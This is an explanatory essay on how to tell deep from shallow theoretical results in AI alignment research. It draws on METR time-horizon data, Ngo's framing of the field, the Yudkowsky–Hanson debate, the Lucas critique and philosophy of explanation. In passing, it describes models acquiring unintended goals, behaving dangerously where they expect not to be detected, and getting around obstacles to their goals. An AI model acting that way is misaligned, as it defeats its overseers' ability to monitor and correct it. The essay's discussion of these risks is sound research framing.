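# Shallow and deep theoretical understanding in alignment research: how to tell them apart

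## What alignment researchers study and why the depth of a result matters

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Researchers study how systems acquire their goals and habits, how people can detect a mismatch between those goals and the intended ones, and how training can prevent it. They study current chatbots and coding assistants, but much of the field's concern is about future systems that may act for long periods with little supervision.

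Some results in alignment research explain one finding in one generation of models, while others are meant to hold for every agent, meaning every system that chooses actions for their expected effects on the world. Roughly, an explanation is deep if it still holds when the causes behind a finding change, and shallow if it doesn't. This matters because developers replace their systems every few months, and a safety method that rests on a shallow result may stop working without anyone noticing.

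### How developers make a large language model

Most current alignment research is about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train an LLM in stages. In the first stage, *pretraining*, they start with random weights and have the network predict each next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. The resulting network can continue almost any text, including news articles, computer programs and threatening letters.

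*Fine-tuning* continues this process on a much smaller set of texts that the developers selected, such as good answers to users' requests. In *reinforcement learning*, the network produces its own answers, the developers' software scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the score.

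Developers choose a neural network's design, training data and scoring method, but the training algorithm produces the procedures that the finished network carries out. A model that scores well in training may therefore have acquired the goal its developers intended, or a different goal that earned the same score. Observers may see no difference until the model is used in a situation that training did not include.

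A finding about LLMs may depend on their architecture, training method or capability, and an experiment on a single model usually won't show which. Architecture is the design of a system, as distinct from its size, data and training method. Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, in which each step of the calculation can draw directly on any earlier part of the text. A recurrent network takes in one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. The training method is the procedure that sets the weights. Capability is what the system can do, measured by the difficulty or length of the tasks it completes. A developer can raise capability without changing the architecture, by training a larger network of the same design or by adding more reinforcement learning.

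### Experiments on present models, and agent foundations

Much alignment research consists of experiments on current models. For example, LLMs often write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and supervisors can read those steps for signs of trouble. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tests how much one of OpenAI's newest models can do without writing these steps. It estimates the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that Astra completes half the time. The rough estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. It is imprecise because Astra solved nearly every task in the set. An experiment like this establishes a fact about a particular model at a particular date, which helps show how far people can rely on reading a model's reasoning.

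Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on agents in general. A simple example of this kind of reasoning is the "money pump", an argument decision theorists have used since the 1950s. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and collects a penny each time. The agent now has A again but is three pennies poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. The argument applies to a person, a company or a computer program, as long as it has stable preferences like these and acts on them. We can't use the argument to find out whether a particular LLM has such preferences.

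An experiment can show that a result is true of a real system, but not whether it is true of the next one. A theoretical result covers every system that fits its assumptions, which may not include any real ones. Some work falls in between, notably interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. Interpretability researchers experiment on current models, often hoping to find general principles.

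This matters more because many researchers care about systems beyond the ones in front of them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opens a series of essays on solving the alignment problem by restricting it to "full-blown superintelligences", which nobody can yet examine. Part of the worry is that some methods may work now for reasons that will not last. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that current techniques rely on human supervision, and that people will not be able to supervise superhuman models reliably. RLHF, for example, works only as well as raters can tell good answers from bad ones. The essay is still optimistic because, on its view, alignment is a machine-learning problem that researchers can study scientifically as models advance. That optimism assumes that what researchers learn from one generation of models carries over, at least in part, to the next.

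### How fast the systems change

The best-known measure of the pace comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the time that a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, begins with people. For most tasks METR pays skilled professionals to make the attempt and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve for the probability of success against human time. With *t* for the human time and *h* for the model's horizon, one can write the curve as

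P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do whatever a person can do in 16 hours, because METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and chooses self-contained tasks that a computer can score. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and an experienced colleague would often need less time.

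METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes on this scale. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Lee (2026), gives 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a figure of "at least 16 hours". That is more than 270 times the figure for GPT-4, which was released a little over three years earlier.

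METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 230 tasks in the suite, many of them related. Lee explains that to estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model completes and some that it fails. Claude Opus 4.6 was already solving some of the hardest tasks, and its estimated time horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

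*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) is a newer report, for which METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

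Models did less well on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that models are trained with reinforcement learning, which needs a score, and developers can produce one easily when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly finds that progress has sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and cautions that the speed-up may not be general.

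The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar and that METR's chart covers only software tasks. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's figures with records of actual work inside AI companies. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview completes four-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam calculates that on real work, models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily business of the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two of them lead its general index of capability.

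These objections are strong against reading the time horizon as a measure of general ability, but weaker against the claim that the systems are changing fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 23% of the time in March 2026 and 46% in October on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours. The test of Astra without a chain of thought gives an idea of how such fast change affects a research finding. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast a median in which models could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra came out that September, and its probable range already included 30 minutes.

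### Ngo's proposal for marking off the field

To decide which of their results to trust for later systems, researchers need to consider both the pace of change and what kind of understanding to look for. The AI researcher Richard Ngo offers a view on the second question in *Defining alignment research* (2024), which is about how to separate alignment research from capabilities research. He considers the usual distinction confused because alignment and capability are primarily properties of AI systems, so classifying research by them requires guessing at its effects.

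Ngo thinks such guesses often fail because important discoveries tend to have uses nobody foresaw. Early physicists, for example, studied the motions of the stars and arrived at laws for objects on Earth. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, since they disagree about how AI might do harm. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, has defended the development of RLHF. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders and among its most pessimistic writers, considers most existing research useless or harmful. Most machine-learning research aims at narrow applications and fits neither category.

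Ngo classifies research by its focus and its approach. He favours focusing on the worst case over average performance, because a model's most dangerous behaviour may be very rare and may occur mainly where the model predicts that nobody will detect it. He compares this to cybersecurity, where software could in principle be secure by design but rarely is unless some team makes security its main priority.

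Ngo also favours science over engineering, and more specifically studying a model's cognition over studying its behaviour. This contrast comes from the history of psychology. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner held that scientists could describe only patterns of behaviour, not inner mental states. Noam Chomsky objected that patterns of stimulus and response could not explain how people handle sentences they have never encountered, and psychologists eventually came to study behaviour and cognition together. Ngo argues that machine learning is where psychology was in the 1950s. Most researchers ask how training data determines what a model does. This is reasonable for narrow tasks, but less so when a model behaves consistently across many different tasks, because an observer cannot deduce internal motives from outward behaviour.

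Ngo arranges these preferences in a grid, with one axis running from the average case to the worst case and the other from engineering to the study of cognition. Alignment research lies near the corner for worst cases and cognition, and capabilities research lies near the opposite corner. He expects work on networks' internal representations to eventually yield principles "powerful enough to generalize even to very intelligent agents in very novel situations". In the comments on the post, he favors mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's calculations, over "more shallow" ways of looking inside the network.

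Readers of the post disagreed with Ngo on several points. One preferred to define alignment research by the researcher's goals. Ngo replied that under this definition, someone could read all of Chris Olah's interpretability work and still not know whether Olah was an alignment researcher, even though Ngo credits him with doing more for alignment than almost anyone. A participant answered that Olah's work was almost entirely irrelevant to alignment. Another reader thought Ngo put too much weight on understanding deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, when a different route to AI might be better. If developers took a different route, even careful knowledge of how today's networks work internally could become much less useful.

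Ngo concedes that each subfield's exact place in the grid is subjective. His criteria also don't guarantee what he hopes for from them, because they concern the aim and method of research, and a result can meet both and still be true of only one model. A team may find the internal mechanism behind a rare and dangerous behaviour in one transformer, but the next model may not contain that mechanism. A regularity in outward behaviour, which Ngo would rank lower, may persist through many generations of models. Other signs are therefore needed to tell which results will last.

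## Depth as stability when underlying causes change

Watching a pattern repeat is not enough to tell which events would end it. That takes knowledge of what produces the pattern, which also lets a person check whether the cause is still at work. Alignment researchers who call a result "deep" or "shallow" usually have something like this in mind. An early statement of the idea comes from a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, though economists and philosophers of science had already reached similar ideas, with clearer examples.

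### Moore's law and its causes

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how quickly AI would improve once AI systems could work on their own design. Hanson relied on the history of economic growth. Yudkowsky considered some of this reasoning "surface" rather than "deep", and Hanson kept asking him what he meant. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) replied that he worries when a claim assumes a regularity at one level (N) will hold after its causes one level down (N − 1) have changed. He called these causes, the underlying processes that produce what people observe, the regularity's causal generators.

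Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had extended the trend well past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky objected that human engineers design the chips, and that the pace of the trend presumably depends partly on how fast they think. By the time computers are that powerful, AI systems may have taken over the engineers' work. The historical data come entirely from a period in which human brains, all running at about the same speed, designed the chips. Anyone who extends the trend past that period assumes, without evidence from the data, that replacing the engineers makes no difference.

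Yudkowsky concluded that whether a claim is surface or deep depends on the kind of change one tries to extrapolate past. He would not have bet against someone who extended Moore's law from 2008 to 2015, although he trusted the trend less than he trusted Mercury to stay in its orbit. A graph of that trend could be good enough for planning a product seven years ahead but useless for forecasting a world where machines do the engineering.

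Almost every pattern, even a *shallow* one, holds under some changes in the underlying causes and fails under others. An explanation is therefore *deep* only relative to a stated range of changes under which it still holds.

Yudkowsky also proposed a way to reason about cases in which the causes do change. Engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before the first launch because they can predict each part precisely. For a project that resembles many earlier ones, people do better to assume that it will go about as those did, because people who imagine each step tend to be too optimistic. When something is new and its causes differ from those of anything before it, nobody can predict the parts precisely or agree on which past cases are similar. For such cases, Yudkowsky recommends the "weak inside view", which means thinking loosely about the causes and keeping only the conclusions that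 have lopsided support.

The method predicts the direction in which Moore's law would change, but not by how much. Yudkowsky imagines engineers who think a million times faster than humans, and expects technology to advance faster as a result. If thinking were the only step that took time, a doubling that used to take two years would take about a minute. But factories and experiments take time too, and chips may run into physical limits. Yudkowsky allows that progress might rise sharply and then stop for good, so he doesn't claim the curve would stay exponential.

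Yudkowsky's account treats human thought as the fixed cause behind Moore's law, but chip designers have long used computers to design the next generation of chips. One of the causes was changing all along, and the trend still continued, perhaps because the design problems became harder at the same time. Someone who knew in the 1970s that engineers would soon have far better tools might have predicted an acceleration and been wrong. Yudkowsky also admitted that he could not think of a historical case in which a surface extrapolation and a causal argument had conflicted, so he had no record of which predicts better.

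Hanson had described four jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and suggested that a fifth might bring a doubling time of a week to a month. Yudkowsky asked why such jumps happen and whether the same causes were still operating. Hanson accepted that the series might not continue roughly as before, and put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. His more basic objection was that no feature of a thing is deep or surface in itself. A hammer's colour and texture don't affect how easy it is to carry in a toolkit, but they are what matters to someone who wants to hang it on a wall. He thought abstractions should be judged by how well they suit a purpose, and that economists had tested theirs for decades.

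Yudkowsky answered that people need causal reasoning to choose an abstraction at all. Hanson had said that volume and mass determine how hard a hammer is to carry. But a thin pin ten feet long has little of either, and anyone who pictures packing it will see that shape matters too. This answer is convincing for hammers, because everybody can picture packing one. Hanson's request for abstractions with a track record is more persuasive for AI self-improvement, which nobody in 2008 could picture in nearly as much detail.

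### The Lucas critique

Macroeconomics has a case of the kind Yudkowsky was looking for, and he has since drawn the comparison himself. In the decades after the Second World War, economists noticed that inflation tended to be higher in years of low unemployment, a relationship they called the Phillips curve. Many took it to mean that governments could have lower unemployment if they accepted somewhat more inflation.

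A simple equation shows what can go wrong. Suppose that, in percentages,

inflation = expected inflation + 0.5 × (5 − unemployment)

When unemployment is below 5%, firms compete for scarce workers, and wages and prices rise faster than people expected. Expected inflation enters because workers and firms take it into account when they agree on wages and set prices. Suppose also that inflation has hovered around 2% for years and everyone expects 2%. An economist who collects the figures will then find that they lie on the line

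inflation = 4.5 − 0.5 × unemployment

On this line, 5% unemployment goes with 2% inflation, and 3% unemployment goes with 3% inflation. A government might well think the lower unemployment is worth one extra point of inflation. It holds unemployment at 3% for three years and then lets it return to 5%. If people expect each year's inflation to match the previous year's, the result is as follows.

| Year | Unemployment | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Inflation predicted by the old line |
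|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 5% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 3% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | 3% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| 4 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 2% |

The policy works as planned for one year. After that, inflation rises by a point a year as long as unemployment stays at 3%, and the old trade-off disappears. When unemployment goes back to 5%, inflation stays at 5%, because people have come to expect it. To bring inflation down by a point a year, the government would have to accept 7% unemployment.

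The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument in 1976, when the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment. People's decisions depend on their expectations, which depend on government policy, so a change of policy alters the equations that economists estimated under the old one. The economist in the example collected the data correctly. The line was accurate while expectations stayed at 2%, but the government changed those expectations by acting on it.

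The same argument applies to the longer equation in the example. It holds through the change of policy only because people keep expecting inflation to match last year's. If a central bank convinced the public that it would keep inflation at 2% whatever happened, people might stop looking at last year's figure, and the table would no longer apply. To hold through that change, a model has to include how people form their expectations.

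Economists have tried to build such models by identifying the "deep" parameters behind consumers' and firms' decisions that depend on forecasts. Estrella and Fuhrer (2003) describe this effort in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* and treat the parameters' stability as a hypothesis that needs testing. In principle, the deep parameters of the standard modern models don't change with policy. But Hurtado, in *DSGE models and the Lucas critique*, notes that economists have found that they do change when the model misdescribes the economy. Some simpler models that leave out expectations have stayed fairly stable in practice. A theory that tries to describe the underlying causes may therefore be less dependable than a plain trend, if the description is wrong or if the actual changes in policy were too small to matter.

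### Galileo's law, Newton's law and invariance

Philosophers of science have tried to say in general what makes one explanation deeper than another. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003) begins by contrasting Newton's explanation of the tides with a shallow explanation, that salt dissolved because someone put it in water. On this account, an explanation consists of some variables, their actual values, and a generalisation that connects the variables to the outcome. It is meant to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

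Hitchcock and Woodward's central term is invariance. Woodward's *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* defines a generalisation as invariant if it would continue to hold under a relevant class of changes. Invariance comes in degrees, and a generalisation can be invariant despite having exceptions. Hitchcock and Woodward focus mainly on changes they call interventions, which alter one variable and affect the outcome only through that variable, as a well-controlled experiment is supposed to do. The wider the range of interventions under which a generalisation holds, the deeper the explanations it can give.

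Galileo's law of fall is a good illustration. For an object that falls near the ground,

*h* = 4.9 *t*²

where *h* is the height of the fall in metres and *t* the time in seconds. A stone that falls for three seconds has fallen 44 metres. The law tells us what would have happened if the height had been different, within limits. It fails on other planets, and it fails for falls that are long compared with the radius of the Earth.

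Newton's laws give a more general formula for short falls,

*h* = ½ (*GM*/*R*²) *t*²

where *M* is the mass of the planet, *R* its radius and *G* a constant of nature. With the Earth's mass and radius, the part before *t*² comes to 4.9, which is Galileo's law. Mars has about 11% of the Earth's mass and 53% of its radius, so there the number is about 1.9, and a stone falls only 17 metres in three seconds. For long falls, Newton's law of gravitation gives a pull that grows as the object comes closer, and one can calculate the time from that. Newton's laws thus explain why Galileo's law is true and under which conditions it would be false.

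Hitchcock and Woodward consider this perhaps the most fundamental way in which one explanation can be deeper than another. Newton turned something that Galileo's law treats as background into a variable. One can write the general pattern as

*y* = *f*(*x*, *c*)

where *y* is the outcome, *x* is what people observed changing, and *c* stands for causes that stayed constant while they collected their data. The data show only how *y* depends on *x* at a single value of *c*. For Galileo's law, *c* is the mass and radius of the Earth. For the Phillips curve it is expected inflation, and for Moore's law it includes the speed at which engineers think. Someone who has the curve for one value of *c* has a shallow regularity. Someone who knows how *f* depends on *c* can calculate what happens when *c* changes.

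Most explanations outside physics are much less stable than Newton's, and Hitchcock and Woodward include a humble example. Suppose that the height *Y* of a plant depends on the water *X*₁ and fertiliser *X*₂ it receives according to

*Y* = *a*₁*X*₁ + *a*₂*X*₂ + *U*

where *U* covers unknown influences. This equation does explain something, because it gives roughly the right answer if the gardener waters a little more or less. It fails if the gardener pours a whole season's water on the plant on the last day. One can repair that by replacing the total with the amount for each week. A theory of how plants grow would remain correct under still more changes, and would be deeper again.

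But the deeper theory may predict the height of this plant less accurately. Hitchcock and Woodward observe that in biology and the social sciences, rules that researchers fit directly to data often predict more accurately than deeper theories within the narrow range the rules cover. They conclude that depth has more than one dimension, and that these dimensions can conflict with each other and with accuracy. An AI company that only wants to know how its current model will behave next week may therefore be right to prefer a shallow regularity.

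Stability indicates depth only when the change affects something on which the outcome depends. The plant equation would still hold after an unrelated change, such as a rise in the price of tea, but so would nearly any other claim about plants. Similarly, if a finding about an LLM still holds after the product is renamed, the finding has not been tested.

### Down to the mechanism or up to the abstraction

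The examples so far suggest that researchers reach depth by moving from the curve to the people or particles that produce it, but several philosophers disagree. Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, points out that on Hitchcock and Woodward's account the deepest explanations always come from fundamental physics, because its laws hold under every physically possible change. Weslake argues that other sciences can sometimes give deeper explanations than physics.

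He uses an example that Woodward had discussed. A cylinder holds one mole of gas, about 6 × 10²³ molecules, with a piston at one end. Someone withdraws the piston while a heater keeps the temperature constant. The gas spreads out and its pressure falls. A physicist could in principle explain the new pressure by following every molecule through every collision. A chemist would use the ideal gas law,

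*PV* = *nRT*

in which *P* is pressure, *V* volume, *n* the amount of gas, *T* temperature and *R* a constant. At constant temperature, twice the volume means half the pressure.

Weslake thinks the molecular account already includes information such as how the pressure depends on the volume, because one could use the fundamental laws to work out the pressure for any volume and any initial arrangement of the molecules. But the account starts from one exact arrangement, so the explanation as a whole fits only that one. He thinks the chemist's explanation is better in this respect, because the ideal gas law explains the same pressure for practically every arrangement. The law would apply even whether the molecules obeyed Newtonian or quantum mechanics. Weslake calls this property abstraction and proposes it as a further dimension of depth, alongside the invariance that Hitchcock and Woodward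 describe. He doesn't think anyone can measure it, but one can sometimes see that one explanation covers every case another does and more.

Hitchcock and Woodward rank the same gas law as shallower than the van der Waals equation, which remains accurate under more conditions. Their judgement and the earlier one can both be correct because they concern different changes. The ideal gas law fails under very strong compression but not when the molecules are rearranged.

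Others favour abstraction for different reasons. Michael Strevens, whose theory Weslake considers the closest to his own, favours it because he thinks an explanation should mention only what made a difference to the outcome. *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability* (Imbert 2013) argues against Woodward that depth depends on the range of circumstances that an explanation identifies as leaving the outcome unchanged. Hitchcock and Woodward focus instead on what would change the outcome.

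Physics has clear examples of what Imbert describes. An object that slides without friction from a height of 5 metres reaches about 10 metres per second at the bottom. One could calculate this from the forces at each point of a particular slide. Conservation of energy gives the same answer, √(2*gh*), for a slide of any shape, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the height. Someone who knows only the forces on one slide may not realise that the shape doesn't affect the final speed.

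Philip Kitcher's account, which predates these, links explanation to unification. He holds that science improves understanding by deriving many facts from the same few patterns of argument, which leaves fewer facts to accept without explanation. Hitchcock and Woodward object that Kitcher cannot allow for degrees of explanatory depth. To rule out absurd explanations, such as that a man failed to become pregnant because he took birth control pills, Kitcher has to say that a less unified explanation explains nothing when a more unified one is available. Galileo's law would then explain nothing once Newton's laws were known. That is hard to accept, and it would remove the distinction between shallow explanations and coincidences.

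Whether a researcher should study a mechanism or leave it out of the description depends on which changes they expect. If the mechanism may change in a way that would alter the outcome, as with the engineers behind Moore's law, the researcher has to study it. A description that leaves the mechanism out will last longer when the outcome stays the same despite variation in the mechanism, as with the molecules in the cylinder. Alignment researchers use both strategies, the first in interpretability and the second in agent foundations, and neither is inherently deeper.

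### What people mistake for depth

A more detailed account isn't always a deeper one. A record of the date and transistor count of every chip ever sold would be far more detailed than Moore's law, but it would reveal no more about what happens after AI systems replace the engineers.

Breadth is easy to mistake for depth because deep theories often apply to many things. Hitchcock and Woodward join Galileo's law to a law about gases with the word "and". The combined law covers both stones and gases, but it explains the fall of a stone no better than Galileo's law does alone. They also mention the microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang, which has a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero in every region of the universe. Hardly any fact applies more widely, but the temperature depends delicately on conditions in the very early universe, and slightly different conditions would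 have changed it everywhere. In a third example, one circuit of nerve cells occurs in animals as different as snails and people, and another occurs in a single species of snail. The rules for the widespread circuit may be no more stable than the rules for the rare one when something alters the cells. Like the radiation's temperature, a regularity that appears in every current LLM could depend delicately on their design and training, which are similar across most of these models.

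Mathematical form does not guarantee depth either. The equation fitted to the old Phillips curve failed as soon as expectations changed. Hitchcock and Woodward construct a worse case by adding a term to Galileo's law that equals zero only at a few chosen heights, so the resulting formula is exact at those heights and wrong at all others. A deep theory can also lack equations, as Darwin's account of natural selection did. It may only rule out some outcomes, as thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion machines.

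A deep theory must be at least approximately true, because a badly wrong explanation won't continue to hold when conditions change. But many true statements are shallow, including the one about the salt. And Newton's theory of gravitation is strictly false, since Einstein's general relativity gives better answers where gravity is very strong, but it remains one of the deepest explanations anyone has found because it is very nearly right across a wide range of changes.

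The greater danger is that reasoning about causes feels deep whether or not it is correct. Another of Yudkowsky's 2008 essays, *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, is an example. He argued that resembling the brain in one respect would not make a computer intelligent, and he compared expecting thought from a neural network to building a computer in the shape of a little person and expecting it to walk. He made an exception only for a network as similar to human brains as those brains are to each other. Networks that resemble the brain far less than that now write working computer programs, and a later reader commented that the passage "has aged poorly". Yudkowsky was right that two things that share one property need not share another, but his expectation about neural networks was wrong, even though he had asked for a causal explanation where others were content with a resemblance.

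In the comments on the essay, Hanson raised the related difficulty that a similarity may look superficial to one person but structural to another who knows the relevant abstractions. A second commenter added that most people who reason from the inside of a problem do worse than those who compare it with past cases, because reasoning from the inside leaves so much room for bias. Both comments are good reasons to doubt anyone's feeling that they have found the right causes, though neither refutes the idea that stability depends on causes.

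### Deep patterns inside a system, and expert systems

Yudkowsky also applies "deep" and "shallow" to the way an AI system solves problems, which is not directly related to how well researchers understand the system. In a written conversation with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Ngo suggested that developers might train an AI to prove mathematical theorems far better than people can, without the AI acquiring any goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was underestimating how much theorem proving has in common with other abilities. He compared it to driving, saying that nobody can train a system to drive red cars very well without also producing nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones.

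Yudkowsky considers patterns of problem-solving deep when they carry over between tasks in this way. He described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a combination of an enormous number of memorised shallow patterns. He conceded that a shallow system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach. It would memorise many patterns from proofs it had found in practice and search through them on a huge scale, without grasping mathematics as abstractly as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but it was consistent with his view of intelligence.

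How deep a system is and how deeply researchers understand it are independent. Researchers could have a deep explanation of a shallow system if, for instance, they knew exactly why its memorised patterns fail on unfamiliar problems. They could also know only a shallow regularity about a system that generalises widely, such as a curve of its rising test scores. Even if GPT-3 did work by shallow patterns, the science of GPT-3 could still be deep, and a theory of it could still hold for later models.

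Computer scientists had argued over the words "shallow" and "deep" long before, when discussing expert systems, which were programs that gave advice in a specialised field using knowledge collected from human experts. MYCIN, for example, helped to diagnose infections. Much of these programs' knowledge took the form of rules, such as "if certain symptoms and test results are present, then suspect a certain bacterium". Critics called such rules shallow because they linked evidence to conclusions without representing the processes in between. They argued that this was why the programs could not handle new problems, failed abruptly rather than gradually, and did not detect when a question was outside their scope.

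Karp and Wilkins (1989), in *An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems*, found too little evidence for that diagnosis. The early programs already used most of the methods that people called deep, along with the shallow ones. The evidence did support the broader claim that the programs lacked knowledge. A program that fails on an unfamiliar case may need a model of the underlying causes, or it may just need more rules, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Karp and Wilkins concluded that deeper methods supplement shallow ones and that an expert system needs both.

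## Whether a deep theory must make new predictions: the dispute over expected utility

Yudkowsky's main example of a deep theory about agents is expected utility theory, which economists and philosophers use as an account of rational choice. In their September 2021 conversation, he and Ngo argued about whether anyone has good reason to trust it as a guide to AI. Ngo asked which predictions the theory had got right in advance, but Yudkowsky thought this was largely the wrong question.

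### What expected utility theory claims

According to the theory, a rational agent gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, that measures how much the agent wants it. The agent weights each utility by the probability of the outcome and takes the action with the highest sum. In symbols,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where *a* is an action, the sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes that action, and U(*o*) is its utility.

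Suppose a traveller can take a bus to the airport, which arrives in time on 90% of days, or a taxi, which always does. Catching the flight has a utility of 10 by bus and 8 by taxi, because of the fare, and missing it has a utility of 0. The expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the bus and 8 for the taxi, so the traveller should take the bus. If the traveller is flying to a wedding and missing the flight has a utility of −20, the expected utility of the bus is 9 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and the taxi is better.

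We can find utilities that make the traveller's choice rational whichever vehicle they pick, so a single choice can't refute the theory. But the theory does exclude some patterns across several choices, such as the circular preferences of the agent in the money pump, because no set of numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

Yudkowsky believes this structure will appear in any system that is good enough at reaching outcomes, whatever it is made of. He often calls the broader idea *consequentialism*, meaning that a system selects its actions for their predicted results. His pessimism about alignment rests on this idea, because a system that selects actions this way will look for ways around any obstacle to its goal. He told Ngo that he didn't need to assume anything more exotic than that to expect a catastrophe.

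### Compression and prohibition

In 2021 the alignment researcher adamShimi went through thirteen years of Yudkowsky's essays and debates to work out what he means by deep knowledge. In adamShimi's reading, deep knowledge is a compressed account of what kinds of hypothesis turn out to be right, useful mostly for knowing what cannot happen.

Yudkowsky's usual comparison is with thermodynamics. A physicist can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without finding the faulty part, because any such machine would have to create energy. But thermodynamics isn't enough to work out which engine to build instead. Yudkowsky treats many alignment proposals the same way. Before studying the details, he expects a proposal to fail if it doesn't deal with an obstacle he considers general. Ruling out possibilities can also support a positive conclusion, since a hypothesis becomes more probable when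 its rivals are eliminated.

He uses "compression" to mean finding principles that are simpler than the knowledge they organise and that let someone rederive most of that knowledge without adding special assumptions. Moore's law summarises decades of figures in one sentence, but it isn't compression in this sense because it helps with nothing beyond those figures.

Yudkowsky's favourite illustration is Einstein's discovery of general relativity. He argues that Einstein studied the other laws of physics and asked what a law of gravity with the same character would look like, rather than working backwards from the movements of the planets. One of Einstein's guiding ideas was that nobody should be able to tell whether they are accelerating one way or the rest of the universe is accelerating the other way. Yudkowsky thinks the deep knowledge here is the principles that led Einstein to the theory,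 more than the theory itself.

Suppose a million hypotheses look equally plausible. To raise the correct one to a probability of 10%, the evidence has to multiply the odds in its favour by about 111,000. Raising it from 10% to 80% takes a further factor of only 36. A scientist who proposes the correct theory as a serious guess has therefore already ruled out most of the alternatives, even if the decisive experiment comes later. Yudkowsky concludes that scientists who repeatedly guess right must have some way of narrowing the possibilities that the official rules of science don't describe.

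Yudkowsky simplified the history when he wrote that Einstein used the orbit of Mercury only to check his finished answer. Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. According to a reader of the reconstruction, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had pointed out that Einstein spent over a year on a wrong track, and that his failure to get Mercury right was one of the things that brought him back. adamShimi replied that Einstein's principles had still reduced an enormous number of possible theories to a few. That seems fair, but Einstein still needed data to find the right one, and this matters for alignment because data about superhuman AI are harder to get. The same reader noted that physicists get much of their data with little effort. A theory of gravity that implies that objects fall away from each other can be rejected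 immediately. Nobody can yet check a theory of superhuman AI so easily.

In *Truly Part Of You*, Yudkowsky suggests that people check their understanding of an idea by asking whether they could regenerate it if it were deleted from their minds. The test gets stricter as more is deleted. He thinks he could prove Pythagoras's theorem again if he forgot every proof. If he forgot the theorem too, he would first have to notice that there was something to prove. He believes he could still manage if someone handed him a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4 and told him that the third side could be calculated. He is less sure that he could reinvent the idea of mathematical proof.

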